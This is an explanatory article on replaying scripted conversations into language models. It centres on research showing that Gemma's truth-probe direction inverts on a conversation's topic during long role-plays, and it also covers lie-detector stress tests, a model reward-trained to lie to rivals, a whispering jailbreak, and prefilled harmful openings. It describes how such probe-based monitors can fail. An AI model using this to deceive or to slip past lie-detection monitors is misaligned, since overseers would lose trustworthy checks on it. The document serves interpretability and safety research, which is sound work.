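# Replaying pre-written conversations onto a language model: what the method reveals about its internal state

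## What does it mean to replay a conversation onto a language model?

Replaying a conversation onto a language model means feeding the model an existing conversation, with the assistant's replies marked as the model's own, and recording either the model's internal activity or what it writes next. Researchers do this to study how a long context changes a model, to test dishonesty detectors, and to see how a model continues from a situation it would rarely reach on its own. The conversation is sometimes one the model really had, but more often the replies come from another model, a human writer, or the same model on another occasion.

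In one such conversation, on 6 and 7 March 2024, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London talked about consciousness with Claude 3 Opus, a model that Anthropic had just released. *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) reports that the conversation ran to 49 turns and about 43,000 words. *A Conversation on Consciousness with Anthropic’s Claude* (Shanahan, 2024) contains the transcript. Shanahan opens with a jailbreak, a prompt meant to get a model past its trained reluctance, by inviting Claude to whisper so that "no one will see this". When he asks about its consciousness, Claude replies that it is "uncertain about the extent to which I am truly conscious or self-aware". Much later, the conversation reaches Buddhism and a passage that Shanahan headed "Claude Gets Seriously Mystical".

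Nearly two years later, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, gave part of this conversation to Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download. They changed the names so that the replies referred to "Gemma", and formatted Shanahan's lines as user messages and Claude's as Gemma's own replies, though Gemma had written none of them. They then ran the model over the result. At successive points in the conversation, they added a yes/no question such as "Do you experience qualia?" (qualia are subjective experiences), supplied the answer, once as "Yes" and once as "No", and recorded Gemma's internal state at that word. For questions on the conversation's topic, the state that had marked the factual answer came to mark the other answer. The conclusions we can draw about Gemma from this depend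 on how a language model computes.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model takes a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software outside the model picks one according to those probabilities, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. Shanahan and Singler point out that no computation happens between one token and the next, or while the user types.

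The network is a stack of layers. At each token's position, every layer receives a vector (a list of numbers, thousands of them in a large model) and passes an updated vector to the layer above. The vector at a given layer and position is called the activation there. Part of each update comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier positions. To do this, each layer computes a "key" and a "value" at every position. The key helps determine how heavily later positions draw on that position, and the value is the information they receive. Neither changes once computed, so the software stores them in a key-value cache to avoid processing the whole text again for each new token.

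Speakers and turns come from the chat template, a format built from special tokens that developers use in training and that everyone must then follow. Google's *Gemma formatting and system instructions* describes the template for Gemma 3, in which each turn consists of an opening marker, the word "user" or "model", the message, and a closing marker. To get a reply, the software writes the opening of a model turn and the network continues from there. To present a line to Gemma as its own, a researcher puts it in a turn labelled "model". The format contains no signature, and nothing checks where the words came from.

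Researchers can't interpret activations just by looking at them, so they train simple classifiers, called probes, to read them. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model write yes/no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and picked out by hand those with unambiguous answers. They ran each question with the right answer filled in and again with the wrong one, and collected the activation at the "Yes" or "No". They then fitted a logistic regression, which learns one weight for each number in the activation, on 90% of the questions and checked it on the remaining 10%. If *h* is the activation, *w* the list of weights and *b* a constant, the probe's score is *w* · *h* + *b*, and a positive score means "factual". The weights define a direction in activation space along which the score rises or falls, which the researchers call the "factuality direction". The fitting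 guarantees only that this direction separated the true and false answers in the training set, in the contexts used for training.

Researchers can also use a direction to steer the model. They add a vector in that direction to the activations while the model runs and check whether its behaviour changes.

Two further quantities can be computed from the model's output probabilities without a probe. The surprise of a token is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave that token just before it appeared. Output entropy, −Σ *p* log *p* over all possible next tokens, measures how widely the model spreads probability among them. Researchers usually give it in nats (units of the natural logarithm). An entropy near zero means the model gives nearly all the probability to one token.

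### Why a replay gives back the original activations

In the transformer, the type of network behind all the models discussed here, information flows only from earlier positions to later ones. For a given layer, then:

activation at position *t* = *F*(weights, *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₜ)

where the *x*'s are the tokens so far. There is no term for who chose them. During a live conversation the software drew each of the model's tokens from the model's own probabilities, and during a replay it takes them from a file. The network receives the same input either way.

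Anyone who has a model's weights and the exact tokens of one of its conversations can therefore recover the activations of every layer at every token, even if nobody recorded them at the time. The same is true of text that another model wrote. If Gemma had happened to sample Claude's replies word for word, its activations would have been the ones that Lampinen and colleagues recorded. Off-policy text thus puts a model in a state that it could in principle have reached by itself but might never reach in practice, since a long reply in another model's style can be extremely improbable.

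The model can still detect a difference between its own text and text from elsewhere. If it had assigned low probability to a run of tokens, its computations at later positions can register that. *From Simulation to Enaction* (Asvin G. and Lindsey, 2026) reports that chat-trained models process their own words differently from those of other models. But any such recognition has to come from the tokens and the model's computations over them, because the model has no separate memory of having written something.

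A replay would match the original computation exactly in theory, but the match is only approximate on a real chip because computers round numbers. Rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. For example, 0.1 + 10²⁰ − 10²⁰ comes to 0 if the addition is done first and 0.1 if the subtraction is. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, gives this example and traces how the problem arises in language models. The same computation on the same batch of requests gives the same result every time, but the chip may add in a different order if the server handles a different number of requests together. The order can also depend on whether the software processes a thousand tokens at once, as in a replay, or one new token against 999 in the cache, as in the live conversation.

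Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large model from Alibaba, to tell them about Richard Feynman 1,000 times, always taking the most probable token, and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City", and the texts diverged further from there. With software that fixes the order of addition, all 1,000 answers were identical. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes the same divergence in models that reason at length before answering, caused by changes in batch size or in the number and version of the chips.

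These results are less worrying for a replay. The cascade happens because a tiny difference changes which token is chosen, and every later token builds on that choice. In a replay the tokens are fixed, so rounding error can't change them. Thinking Machines also measured something close to a pure replay. In reinforcement learning, one program generates text with a model and another runs the model over that text to train it. The two programs' probabilities differed by a Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of the distance between two distributions) of about 0.001, with occasional spikes, and by exactly 0 once the arithmetic matched. A difference that small might flip the result of a probe whose score is right at its threshold, but such a result was already fragile.

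### What a transcript leaves out

All this assumes the complete token sequence is available, but researchers usually have only a transcript, which is the part of the sequence that someone chose to save.

Shanahan's transcript is "full, unabridged" as a record of what he and Claude wrote, but it does not show a system prompt, the instructions that a company places ahead of the user's first message. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that Claude's web interface, which Shanahan used, starts every conversation with one that includes the current date, and that updates to it do not reach developers who connect to the model directly. A system prompt was almost certainly in force during his conversation. On 7 March, the conversation's second day, Willison's *The Claude 3 system prompt, explained* (2024) linked to a breakdown of the prompt by Amanda Askell of Anthropic. The prompt may also have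 been relevant to the subject of the conversation. According to The Decoder's *Why Anthropic's Claude 3 seems more human than other chatbots*, a single line in it could lead Claude to fake self-awareness more than other chatbots do. The omission does not affect the Gemma experiment, which did not try to reconstruct what went on inside Claude. Anthropic would need more than the published text to do that, because leaving out a passage at the very beginning changes the activations at every later position.

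The loss of hidden reasoning is subtler. Many current models write out a chain of thought before the visible reply, and applications usually hide it from the user. Google's *Gemma 4 Prompt Formatting* also instructs developers to delete it from earlier turns before they send the conversation back for the next one, though it has to stay within a turn that involves calls to outside tools. While Gemma was generating its second reply in a chat without such calls, the reasoning stood directly before the reply and shaped its activations. When the third turn began, the software had removed that reasoning, and the network processed the second reply again without it. A replay of the visible transcript matches this later state, but a researcher who wants to know what the model was computing when it produced the reply needs the earlier one.

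The text doesn't record interventions on the model either. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama-3.1-70B, a model from Meta, answer a request such as "Think of a food" and then report whether someone had inserted the beginning of its answer. Before the report, they replaced the keys and values for the user's request in the key-value cache with those for a request about one particular food. This could change the report from "not prefilled" to "prefilled" even though the text of the answer was the same. In the saved conversation, the report would look like a mistake, and a replay would not reproduce its cause without the same replacement. The saved text also doesn't show any steering vectors applied in the original run.

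Some records gain material that was not in the original conversation. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models* that Inspect, a widely used program for running evaluations, had added hidden tags to messages from OpenAI's GPT-5.2 when it reloaded them. The tags were visible only in the raw requests. Shanahan's transcript has thematic headings that were not in the conversation, and it prints the whispered stage directions without the asterisks that appear around them in his paper with Singler. He kept his typing errors, "in case they were in any way relevant to the generation", which was right because correcting a typo changes the sequence of tokens the network receives. Even perfectly preserved text can cause trouble, since the software has to split it into tokens again and may split it in different places than when the model wrote it.

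### From the model's own words to a written script

In reinforcement learning, a policy is the rule a system uses to choose its next action. A language model's actions are tokens. Text is on-policy if the model itself generated it in the context where it now appears. All other text is off-policy, whether it is close to what the model would have written or far from it.

A model's own transcript, with the context intact, is the closest to how the model would behave. Text that the model wrote in response to something else is slightly further away. Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama respond to "Describe haggis", kept the opening words "Haggis is", and placed them after the request to think of a food. Llama wrote those words, but it might well have picked another food if it had answered the second request itself. Whether a text is on-policy therefore depends on its context, and a model's past outputs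 do not stay on-policy when a researcher moves them to a different one.

A conversation can also contain edited text. Shanahan held a second long conversation with Claude, this time in Anthropic's interface for developers, which lets the user change the model's replies before continuing. He did this twice to finish replies that had broken off, adding seven words in all, and once to add an imaginary file to an imaginary computer that Claude was playing. These edits made up a tiny share of the 14,000-word conversation. But running the imaginary file set off the rest of the role play, so the number of words changed is a poor guide to how much an edit matters.

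Replies taken from another model, such as Claude's replayed onto Gemma, are further from what the model would have written itself, but they were at least written in response to the user, turn by turn. In a script, one author writes both sides and decides in advance where the conversation will end up. For example, Lampinen and colleagues asked Google's Gemini to write a dispute between two copies of a language model about whether they were conscious. They also wrote by hand a three-turn dialogue in which the user announces "opposite day" and the assistant then gives wrong answers.

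The order is rough, because a close relative of a model may write replies nearer to the model's habits than the model's own words used out of context. Surprise, which is −log *p* for a token with probability *p*, can help measure how far text departs from those habits. When a model samples from its unaltered probabilities, the expected surprise of the next token equals the output entropy, because averaging −log *p* over tokens drawn with probability *p* gives −Σ *p* log *p*. This equality need not hold for text from another source, and where that text's surprise is well above the entropy, it departs from what the model would have written. The comparison covers only wording, so a script could match Gemma's style perfectly and still have Gemma claim to be a god.

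Fully live comparisons are uncommon. Lampinen and colleagues ran one by putting Shanahan's side of the conversation to Gemma again and letting it answer for itself, with similar results. They had to adjust some of his questions to fit Gemma's answers, but apart from those changes, Gemma was still answering questions that Shanahan had thought up in response to Claude.

### Whole turns, opening words and what comes after

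Researchers can insert text at different places. Wang and colleagues used three. In one arrangement they supplied a complete past reply, closed the turn, and had the user ask for a final answer. In another they supplied roughly the first 25 words of a reply, cut off in mid-sentence, so that the model had to carry on from there. The last put the unfinished text into the model's reasoning, before any visible reply. All three count as prefills, text inserted into the model's own turn, but they leave the model with different amounts of room. After a closed turn it can change its mind in a fresh message. In the middle of a sentence it has to get out of the sentence first. (Engineers also say "prefill" for the stage at which the software processes any prompt before generation starts. That is a different use of the word.)

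Researchers also choose whether to read the model's activations or sample a continuation. Reading activations requires no output from the model, so researchers can examine answers it would not have given. This is why Lampinen and colleagues filled in both "Yes" and "No" for every question. Repeated readings also give the same result, apart from rounding. However, a reading at a supplied "Yes" shows how the model represents that answer once it is there, not whether the model would have said it or whether the representation would have caused it to. Sampling a continuation does show behaviour, but the result varies by chance, so one continuation is weak evidence. From the first generated token onward, the model is also adding its own words to a history that somebody else wrote.

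What researchers measure often depends on their access to the model. Only those who have a model's weights can read its activations, which is why many experiments use Gemma and Llama, whose weights are public. With a closed model, outsiders can at most insert text and see what the model writes, and only if the provider allows it. Wang and colleagues found 22 models that allowed insertion through OpenRouter, a service that gives users access to many companies' models.

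### Why researchers replay conversations

The plainest reason to replay a conversation is to give different models the same text. In live conversations with the same person, two models say different things within a turn or two and the person then responds differently, so any later difference between the models has several possible causes. Lampinen and colleagues replayed their conversations through Gemma models with 4, 12 and 27 billion parameters and could attribute the differences to the models, though they could not tell whether the cause was size itself or the smallest model's weaker handling of long text.

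Replay can also put a model in states that are hard to produce on demand. Developers want to know whether a model that has started on a seriously harmful course would continue it, but Wang and colleagues note that it is difficult to get a model to write such a beginning itself. So evaluators write the beginning, or borrow it from elsewhere, and let the model take over. Because the model didn't write the beginning, the result isn't a sample of its natural behaviour.

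A model replaying a pre-written conversation is "in an unfamiliar state", as Asvin G. and Lindsey put it, and may act differently than it would if it had generated its own responses.

Because the text is fixed, researchers can also replay the same conversation to try a new probe, examine another layer or ask a better question. They can stop after the third turn, ask about qualia, then discard the question and its answer before continuing to the fourth turn. In a live conversation, each question would become part of the history and influence everything after it. Branching in this way does not remove a question's effect on its own answer, and Lampinen and colleagues concede that asking may shift the representations they measure.

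Finally, replay is fast and easy to repeat. A model generates text one token at a time, but it can process many positions of an existing text at once, and the software can reuse the cached conversation for each new question. Shanahan's conversation took him parts of two days, but a laboratory can replay the transcript without a human partner on every model it wants to compare.

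## What changes inside a model when a scripted conversation is replayed onto it?

The most detailed account comes from Lampinen and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who published their experiments in January 2026. They followed the factuality direction in Gemma 3 27B through several replayed conversations. The direction kept separating true from false on ordinary facts, but on the subject of the conversation it came to rank false answers above true ones.

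### Questions with known answers

To make "Yes" the true answer as often as "No", Lampinen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each question so that the opposite answer became true. A probe trained on an unbalanced set could succeed just by telling the two words apart, because they produce different activations.

Some of the questions were generic ones about basic science or the model itself ("Are you a large language model?"), and no conversation should change their answers. For each conversation, the researchers also made questions about its subject and expected Gemma's answers to change. The probe was trained only on the generic questions, so before using it to study the replay, the researchers had to check that it worked on the new subject. They did this by asking the topic questions in an empty prompt, which they call turn 0.

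They repeated the questions, with both answers filled in, after each turn of the replay. They recorded activations from every layer but based the main results on one, the layer where the probe did best on generic questions kept out of its training. They tested the probe on those questions in an empty prompt, in the opposite-day dialogue, and in the conversations they were going to study.

That last choice is a weakness because it favours a layer where generic facts stay readable during the conversation, so it may exaggerate the finding that they do. The choice didn't use the topic questions, so it is much less likely to have caused the inversion.

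### The margin score

To sum up how well the probe separates true answers from false ones at a given point, Lampinen and colleagues compute a margin:

margin = Σᵢ [ φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁺) − φ(*q*ᵢ, *a*ᵢ⁻) ]

Here *q*ᵢ is a question, *a*ᵢ⁺ is its true answer, *a*ᵢ⁻ is its false answer, and φ is the probe's score at the answer word, *w* · *h* + *b*. For each question, the formula subtracts the false answer's score from the true answer's score, then adds up the differences.

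Suppose a set has only two questions, both invented for this example, along with their scores:

| Question | True answer | Before: true / false answer | Difference | After: true / false answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can a blocked chakra break a bone? | No | +3 / −2 | +5 | −2 / +2 | −4 |
| Can people recover from a cold without opening a chakra? | Yes | +2 / −1 | +3 | +1.5 / +0.5 | +1 |
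| **Margin** | | | **+8** | | **−3** |

The margin falls from 8 to −3, although the probe still ranks the answers to the second question correctly. A negative margin means the wrong rankings outweigh the right ones, but some questions may not have flipped. The margin is a sum, so its size also grows with the number of questions, and its sign is more informative than its size when comparing different sets of questions.

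The constant *b* appears in both scores, so it cancels out of the margin, as does any shift that affects both answers equally. If the conversation lowered all four scores in the table by 10, the probe would classify every answer as non-factual, but the margin would stay the same. A smaller shift like this happened in the consciousness conversation, where the scores of all answers drifted towards the non-factual side. Lampinen and colleagues therefore also plotted the true and false answers separately, and the inversion was still clear.

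A probe with a margin of zero doesn't, on balance, separate the answers. If the margin is strongly negative, the probe separates them well but ranks them in the wrong order.

### Opposite day

The simplest test was the opposite-day dialogue. The user announces that it is opposite day, and the scripted assistant plays along by denying it. In the next two exchanges, the assistant says that the Fortune 500 companies are in Antarctica and that the Earth is about a million times larger than the sun.

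For this test, the researchers trained the probe only on questions in an otherwise empty prompt. At turn 0, it cleanly separated true from false answers to new questions. The separation became much weaker after the announcement and reversed over the next two turns. An ethics probe, trained the same way on yes/no questions about right and wrong, also reversed. Gemma's answers followed the game, with its accuracy on general facts falling from 99.0% to 11.8%.

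It is unlikely that three short exchanges changed what Gemma encodes about the size of the sun. Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe had never isolated factuality. Developers train chat models to answer truthfully, so with no earlier conversation, the true answer is also the one the model is supposed to give. A probe trained under those conditions could be detecting either property. In opposite day the two differ, and the probe's output matched the answer that the game called for.

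Jayabahu works this problem out exactly in *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026). In his game, a prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally and give the opposite value to a rival. On ally trials, the true bit and the prescribed answer are always the same, so a "truth" probe and a "prescribed answer" probe trained on those trials have identical labels and end up identical. On rival trials the two labels are opposites, so the higher the probe scores against one, the lower it must score against the other, by the same amount.

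Jayabahu measures this with AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5, perfect ranking gives 1, and perfectly reversed ranking gives 0. If an ally-trained probe has an AUROC of *a* for truth on rival trials, its AUROC for the prescribed answer is 1 − *a*.

He then trained Gemma 2 9B with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. A probe trained on ally trials scored 0.006 for truth on rival trials at the final layer, which is almost perfect inversion. A probe trained on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations. The comparison isn't quite fair, since the second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled rival trials. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may be detecting a copy of it. Even so, the true bit was available in the activations despite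 the first probe's inverted score.

Lampinen and colleagues had used a similar remedy. They added opposite-day versions of the generic questions to the probe's training set and labelled each answer by whether it was really true, so a direction that tracked the prescribed answer would get those examples wrong. They used this more robust probe for their main results on long conversations.

### Consciousness and chakras

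One of the long conversations was part of Shanahan's exchange with Claude about consciousness. The other was a role-play about chakras, the energy centres of the body in some Indian religious traditions. The assistant starts by describing the chakras' spiritual power and ends by calling itself a god.

The researchers included the chakras conversation partly because its questions, such as whether Gemma is a god, should have less disputable answers. For "Do you experience qualia?", they count "No" as factual. A reader who thinks that question is open can accept that Gemma's activations changed without agreeing that they changed from right to wrong.

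In both conversations, the margin for generic questions stayed positive and roughly level, while the margin for topic questions started positive and ended negative. Training the probe on opposite-day examples did not prevent this. Lampinen and colleagues got similar curves with the older probe, which was trained without those examples, so a simple confusion between true and prescribed answers probably doesn't explain the inversion.

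Gemma's own answers shifted as well. The table shows how often they were correct in each context.

| Questions | Empty prompt | Opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| Model identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

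After the chakras conversation, Gemma got every question about chakras wrong. After the consciousness conversation, it still gave the "factual" answer to more than a third of the questions about consciousness. Accuracy on general facts barely changed in either case. Questions about the model's identity also count as generic, but accuracy on them fell to 63.3% after the chakras conversation. This makes sense because the assistant claims to be a god in that conversation, which bears on whether it is a language model. The generic and topic questions therefore overlap somewhat.

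Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, define a "belief shift" as a change in a model's answers or choice of actions after context has built up. They write this as a change in the distribution of answers from *p*(*y* | *x*, ∅) to *p*(*y* | *x*, *c*), where *x* is the question, *c* the context and ∅ an empty context. The accuracies in the table show such a shift. The definition covers only output, and a model's output could change while its activations still marked the old answer as true, which is what a developer who wanted a lie detector would hope for. Lampinen and colleagues found that the activations shifted with the answers along the direction they measured. A monitor that used this probe to stop a conversation whenever it classified an answer as non-factual would have let through many false claims about chakras and stopped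 the conversation at the corrections.

The evidence covers few conversations. Each one needs its own set of questions, and the researchers acknowledge that this kept the number small.

### An argument, a retraction and two stories

A conversation can change a model's activations through its subject matter or through the role it gives the model. Lampinen and colleagues tried several other scripts to separate these two effects.

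In the scripted dispute between two copies of a language model, the margin for questions about consciousness began to swing back and forth after a few turns, depending on which side Gemma was playing. If the margin tracked only the accumulated talk of conscious machines in the context, it would have moved steadily in one direction. However, the side Gemma was playing had also just spoken, so the swings could partly reflect the most recent text.

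The researchers also added a single exchange to the end of the chakras conversation. In it, the user tells the assistant that it has been under evaluation and asks it to review the conversation for anything problematic. In the scripted reply, the assistant criticises its own earlier claims, with examples. This moved the margin for chakra questions considerably back towards the true answers, but not above zero. Because one critical reply undid much of the effect of a long conversation, the change does not seem to be deeply fixed.

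The same exchange unexpectedly worsened the margin for generic questions, though Gemma still answered about 95% of them correctly. The researchers suggest that a scripted self-criticism might make the model less confident in whatever it answers next, but they did not test this.

Stories had a much weaker effect. In these scripts, the user asks for a story, the assistant writes one, and the questions follow. The margin hardly changed after a science fiction story about a civilisation hidden inside the sun. It moved somewhat more after a story about a language model that becomes conscious and shares the name of the model being tested, but still far less than in the conversations. So mentioning a conscious Gemma throughout the context is not enough to produce the full effect. Lampinen and colleagues conclude that models adapt more when a conversation casts them in a role than when the pretence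 is explicit.

That reading is reasonable, but the stories and conversations differ in other ways that could each explain part of the gap. Each story comes in one long reply, while each conversation spans many. In the conversations, the assistant also makes claims about itself in the first person, and the user goes along with them. Fiction could still change a model's activations despite its weak effects on factuality. *Meandering on Manifolds*, a case study from the interpretability company Goodfire, tracks how a model's representations of human emotions change from sentence to sentence as it reads short stories.

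### Other layers, models and probes

The choice of layer matters little beyond the early layers. Lampinen and colleagues repeated the analysis across Gemma's layers at the end of each conversation. They could not reliably read factuality in the early layers, even for generic questions. It became readable at around layers 24 to 26, and the results were fairly stable from there on, especially for the chakras conversation. Generic and topic questions kept the same order at every layer.

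Model size mattered more. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma flipped by the end of both conversations, though somewhat less strongly than the 27-billion one, and the 4-billion version showed little reliable change on the topic questions. This is unsurprising, since larger models are generally better at picking things up from their context, but a researcher who tests only a small model might miss changes that occur in a large one.

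The evidence that a long conversation causes the inversion comes only from the Gemma family. The researchers also tried Qwen3 14B, but even with an empty prompt it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly, which is close to chance, so they could not tell whether a conversation had shifted it. They ran only the opposite-day test on it, and the probes for factuality and ethics flipped as they had in Gemma, with more noise. However, the researchers attribute the result of that test to the prescribed answer.

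The researchers also tried Contrast-Consistent Search, a kind of probe that Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022 and that needs no labels. It looks for a direction along which the "Yes" and "No" versions of a question get consistent, opposite readings, since they can't both be true. A probe trained without the researchers' labels might have found something more basic than the one trained with them.

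The search did no better than the supervised probe. Lampinen and colleagues ran it 100 times and kept the 70 runs that classified at least 90% of new generic questions correctly in an empty prompt. The directions from those runs usually also classified the topic questions correctly in an empty prompt. After a long conversation, they were often at or below chance on the topic questions, and many also misclassified generic questions, which the supervised probe had handled well.

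### Steering in the wrong direction

Because the researchers supplied the answer, readings taken at that point can't show what would make Gemma choose it. To find out how a direction affects behaviour, Lampinen and colleagues had to work one step before the answer.

They trained new probes at the token just before the answer to predict whether the right answer was "Yes" or "No". The training set again contained generic questions, asked both in an empty prompt and on opposite day. They then pushed Gemma's activations along the resulting direction to see which way its answers moved.

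The push made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" in an empty prompt, and it had a similar effect after the consciousness conversation. After the chakras conversation, it made Gemma more likely to answer "No". An engineer who tested this intervention on short prompts and one long conversation could have wrongly concluded that it was safe to use in the next one.

The steering experiment doesn't show that the directions from the earlier experiments affect behaviour, because it used a different position and a different probe. A probe can read information accurately and still have little effect on behaviour when used for steering. In Jayabahu's game, one probe read the true bit perfectly, but pushing the reward-trained Gemma along its direction produced at most 2 truthful answers in 1,000 at the layers and strengths he tried. In another version of the model, which was prompted to lie, steering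 with the probe that read the truth badly changed the answers much more than steering with the probe that read it well.

### Is the true answer still in the activations?

It is tempting to say that Gemma no longer represents the true answer by the end of the chakras conversation. The margin can't establish that, and a little geometry shows why. Because *b* cancels, we can rewrite the formula as

margin = *w* · *D* = |*w*| |*D*| cos θ

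where *D* is the sum of the differences between the activation at each true answer and the activation at the matching false one, and θ is the angle between *D* and the probe's direction *w*. The probe stays fixed during the conversation, so only *D* can change. The margin turns negative when the angle passes 90 degrees. True and false answers can be as far apart as ever at that point, but along a line that now points away from the probe's.

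Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026), in *How Context Shapes Truth*, measured a related kind of rotation in four models with 3 to 12 billion parameters. They had each model support or refute a statement, with and without a relevant passage in the prompt, and took the difference between its activations for the true and the false response. They then measured the angle by which adding the passage rotated this difference.

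In the early layers, the directions separating true from false with and without context were almost at right angles, but this means little because truth is hard to read from those layers. The angle fell sharply in the middle layers, then levelled off or rose again, but never reached zero. Passages that contradicted what a model had learned in training changed this direction more than passages that agreed with it. Context also usually increased the separation between true and false, although results at the final layer were mixed outside the Llama model. The study used reference passages rather than conversations, and the researchers read the activations before the response rather than at the answer. Still, the results make it less surprising that a probe with a fixed direction makes errors when the context contradicts the facts.

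An inverted probe is still informative, because anyone who knew it had flipped on chakra questions could reverse its outputs and recover many of the true answers. But the probe had not flipped on generic questions, so the same reversal would introduce errors there. A useful monitor would need one rule that worked for both kinds of question at every stage of the conversation, without advance information about which questions the conversation had affected.

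Researchers might find such a rule by training a new probe inside the conversation, but retraining can itself make the model's representation appear to change. Jayabahu gave Llama 3.1 8B a series of system prompts that told it to deceive rivals in different ways. When he trained a fresh probe for each prompt, the AUROC for truth on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as if some prompts had reversed the model's representation of truth. When he used one fixed probe for all the prompts, the range was 0.875 to 1.000, so much of the apparent change had come from retraining. For the prompt with the largest gap between the two probes, both classified the ally trials perfectly, but on the same rival trials the fresh probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986.

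Lampinen and colleagues avoided this by keeping one probe throughout each conversation. But fixed probes can also mislead. In a harder version of Jayabahu's game, where the model had to work the bit out from a comparison, a probe from the original game scored as low as 0.282, while new probes reached 1.000. A fixed probe's score can therefore drop because the information has moved, even if the model still has it.

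### Better training data, shorter contexts

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) offer the strongest reason to think that a better probe could still work when a model changes role. They gave three models, including Gemma 3 27B, one-line system prompts such as "You are a staunch flat-earther" and asked questions the character would get wrong. The 15 characters ranged from astrologers to Harry Potter wizards. In their stricter test, they placed both the character's false answer and the model's ordinary true answer after the same character prompt, much as Lampinen's group had filled in both "Yes" and "No". A probe then had to rank true answers above false ones without relying on differences in the prompt.

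Several of the eight earlier probes failed badly. One, built from pairs of instructions to be honest or untruthful, scored 0.982 on Gemma 3 when each answer appeared under the prompt that had produced it, but only 0.201 when both answers appeared under the character's prompt.

Von Klinski and colleagues then trained their own probe on simple facts about cities, translations and chemical elements. They added "forced-opposite" examples, in which a system prompt tells the model to answer "No" when the right answer is "Yes", or the reverse, and labelled each answer by whether it was actually true. This resembles the opposite-day remedy. Their probe averaged 0.900 on Gemma 3 in the stricter test. One earlier probe, with a far larger training set, did slightly better at 0.934, but did worse than theirs on the other two models.

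The forced-opposite examples taught the probe to disregard orders and also helped it rank true answers above a character's false beliefs. In a separate test, the prompt described a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 times 6 is 13 but may or may not say so. On Gemma 3, a similar probe trained without the forced-opposite examples scored 0.000, meaning it ranked the answers that agreed with Nora above the true ones every time, while the probe trained with them scored 0.999.

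The length of the context may explain why much the same remedy failed to stop the inversion in the long conversations. A one-line prompt only tells the model whom to play, whereas in the chakras conversation the assistant has already made a series of false claims, and the topic questions are about those claims. On Gemma 3, the new probe scored 0.999 on the astrologer, perhaps the closest of the 15 characters to the chakra guide. Its lowest score was 0.693, on the British wizard. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that fictional worlds may be harder because the training data describes them at length and consistently, so facts about them become entangled with facts about the real world. A long role-play might similarly build up a consistent world of its own, though nobody has shown this.

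Where the researchers read the activations may matter too. Lampinen's group read them at "Yes" or "No", while von Klinski and colleagues read them at the token that ends the reply, after the model has processed the whole answer. On Llama 3.3 70B, this change alone raised a simple truth probe's score from 0.607 to 0.898 in the stricter test. A direct comparison would run the new probe on the consciousness and chakras conversations. Von Klinski and colleagues studied only single-turn exchanges and left long conversations to future work.

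Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) also give a less dramatic picture in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*. They had Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B play historical characters such as Darwin. They set up some characters with a detailed system prompt, and others by filling the context with up to 32 questions and first-person answers about the character's life, without giving the name. They then presented the models with false statements that the character would have believed, such as the claim that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected.

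Under the system prompt, Llama took on the character's identity in every identity test, but the probe's truth scores shifted only slightly. As expected, for all 15 historical characters, the scores stayed higher for falsehoods the character believed than for those the character rejected. But on the whole, the probe still rated the believed falsehoods as false.

This seems to conflict with the inversion in Gemma. Sturgeon and colleagues put the statements in the user's turn, so the model was reading claims rather than making them, but they report that their results did not change significantly when they put the statements in the assistant's turn. The content of the context may better explain the difference. Thirty-two facts about Darwin's life establish who is speaking, but they include no argument about the aether. The conversations that inverted Gemma's readings discussed at length the claims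 that the researchers then tested, while readings for generic facts, which those conversations never touched, mostly stayed where they were. If so, truth readings change less because of the role itself than because of the claims a model has already made in it. The two groups used different models and probes, though, so this explanation remains a guess.

### What might cause the shift

Lampinen and colleagues observe that the pattern fits a model that adapts to whatever role the conversation gives it, an alternative to the interpretation that its beliefs change, but they did not establish a mechanism. They also cite Bigelow and colleagues, who treat such changes as updates to a model's estimate of which hidden concepts are at work in the context. On that view, each reply about spiritual power would be further evidence about what kind of conversation this is. Adarsh and colleagues suggest a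 more mechanical explanation for the rotation they saw in later layers. Earlier research had found that some attention heads, which fetch information from earlier positions, promote what the model learned in training, while others promote what is in the context. When the two conflict, the competition may continue into the later layers and keep rotating the direction that separates true from false.

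Neither suggestion has been tested on the replayed conversations, but the shift matters for interpretability tools whatever its cause. Sparse autoencoders, for example, break activations into thousands of "features", which researchers label by looking at the texts where each one is active. The labels are useful only if a feature keeps its meaning throughout a text. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) had already argued in *Priors in Time* that such methods neglect how representations change over a text, and Lampinen and colleagues agree. A researcher who labelled a feature on short prompts would need to check the label again late in a long conversation. The check would need to include questions about the conversation's subject, because the label could still appear to hold on generic questions when the feature's meaning had flipped on those about the subject.

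## Does it matter whether the model wrote the words itself?

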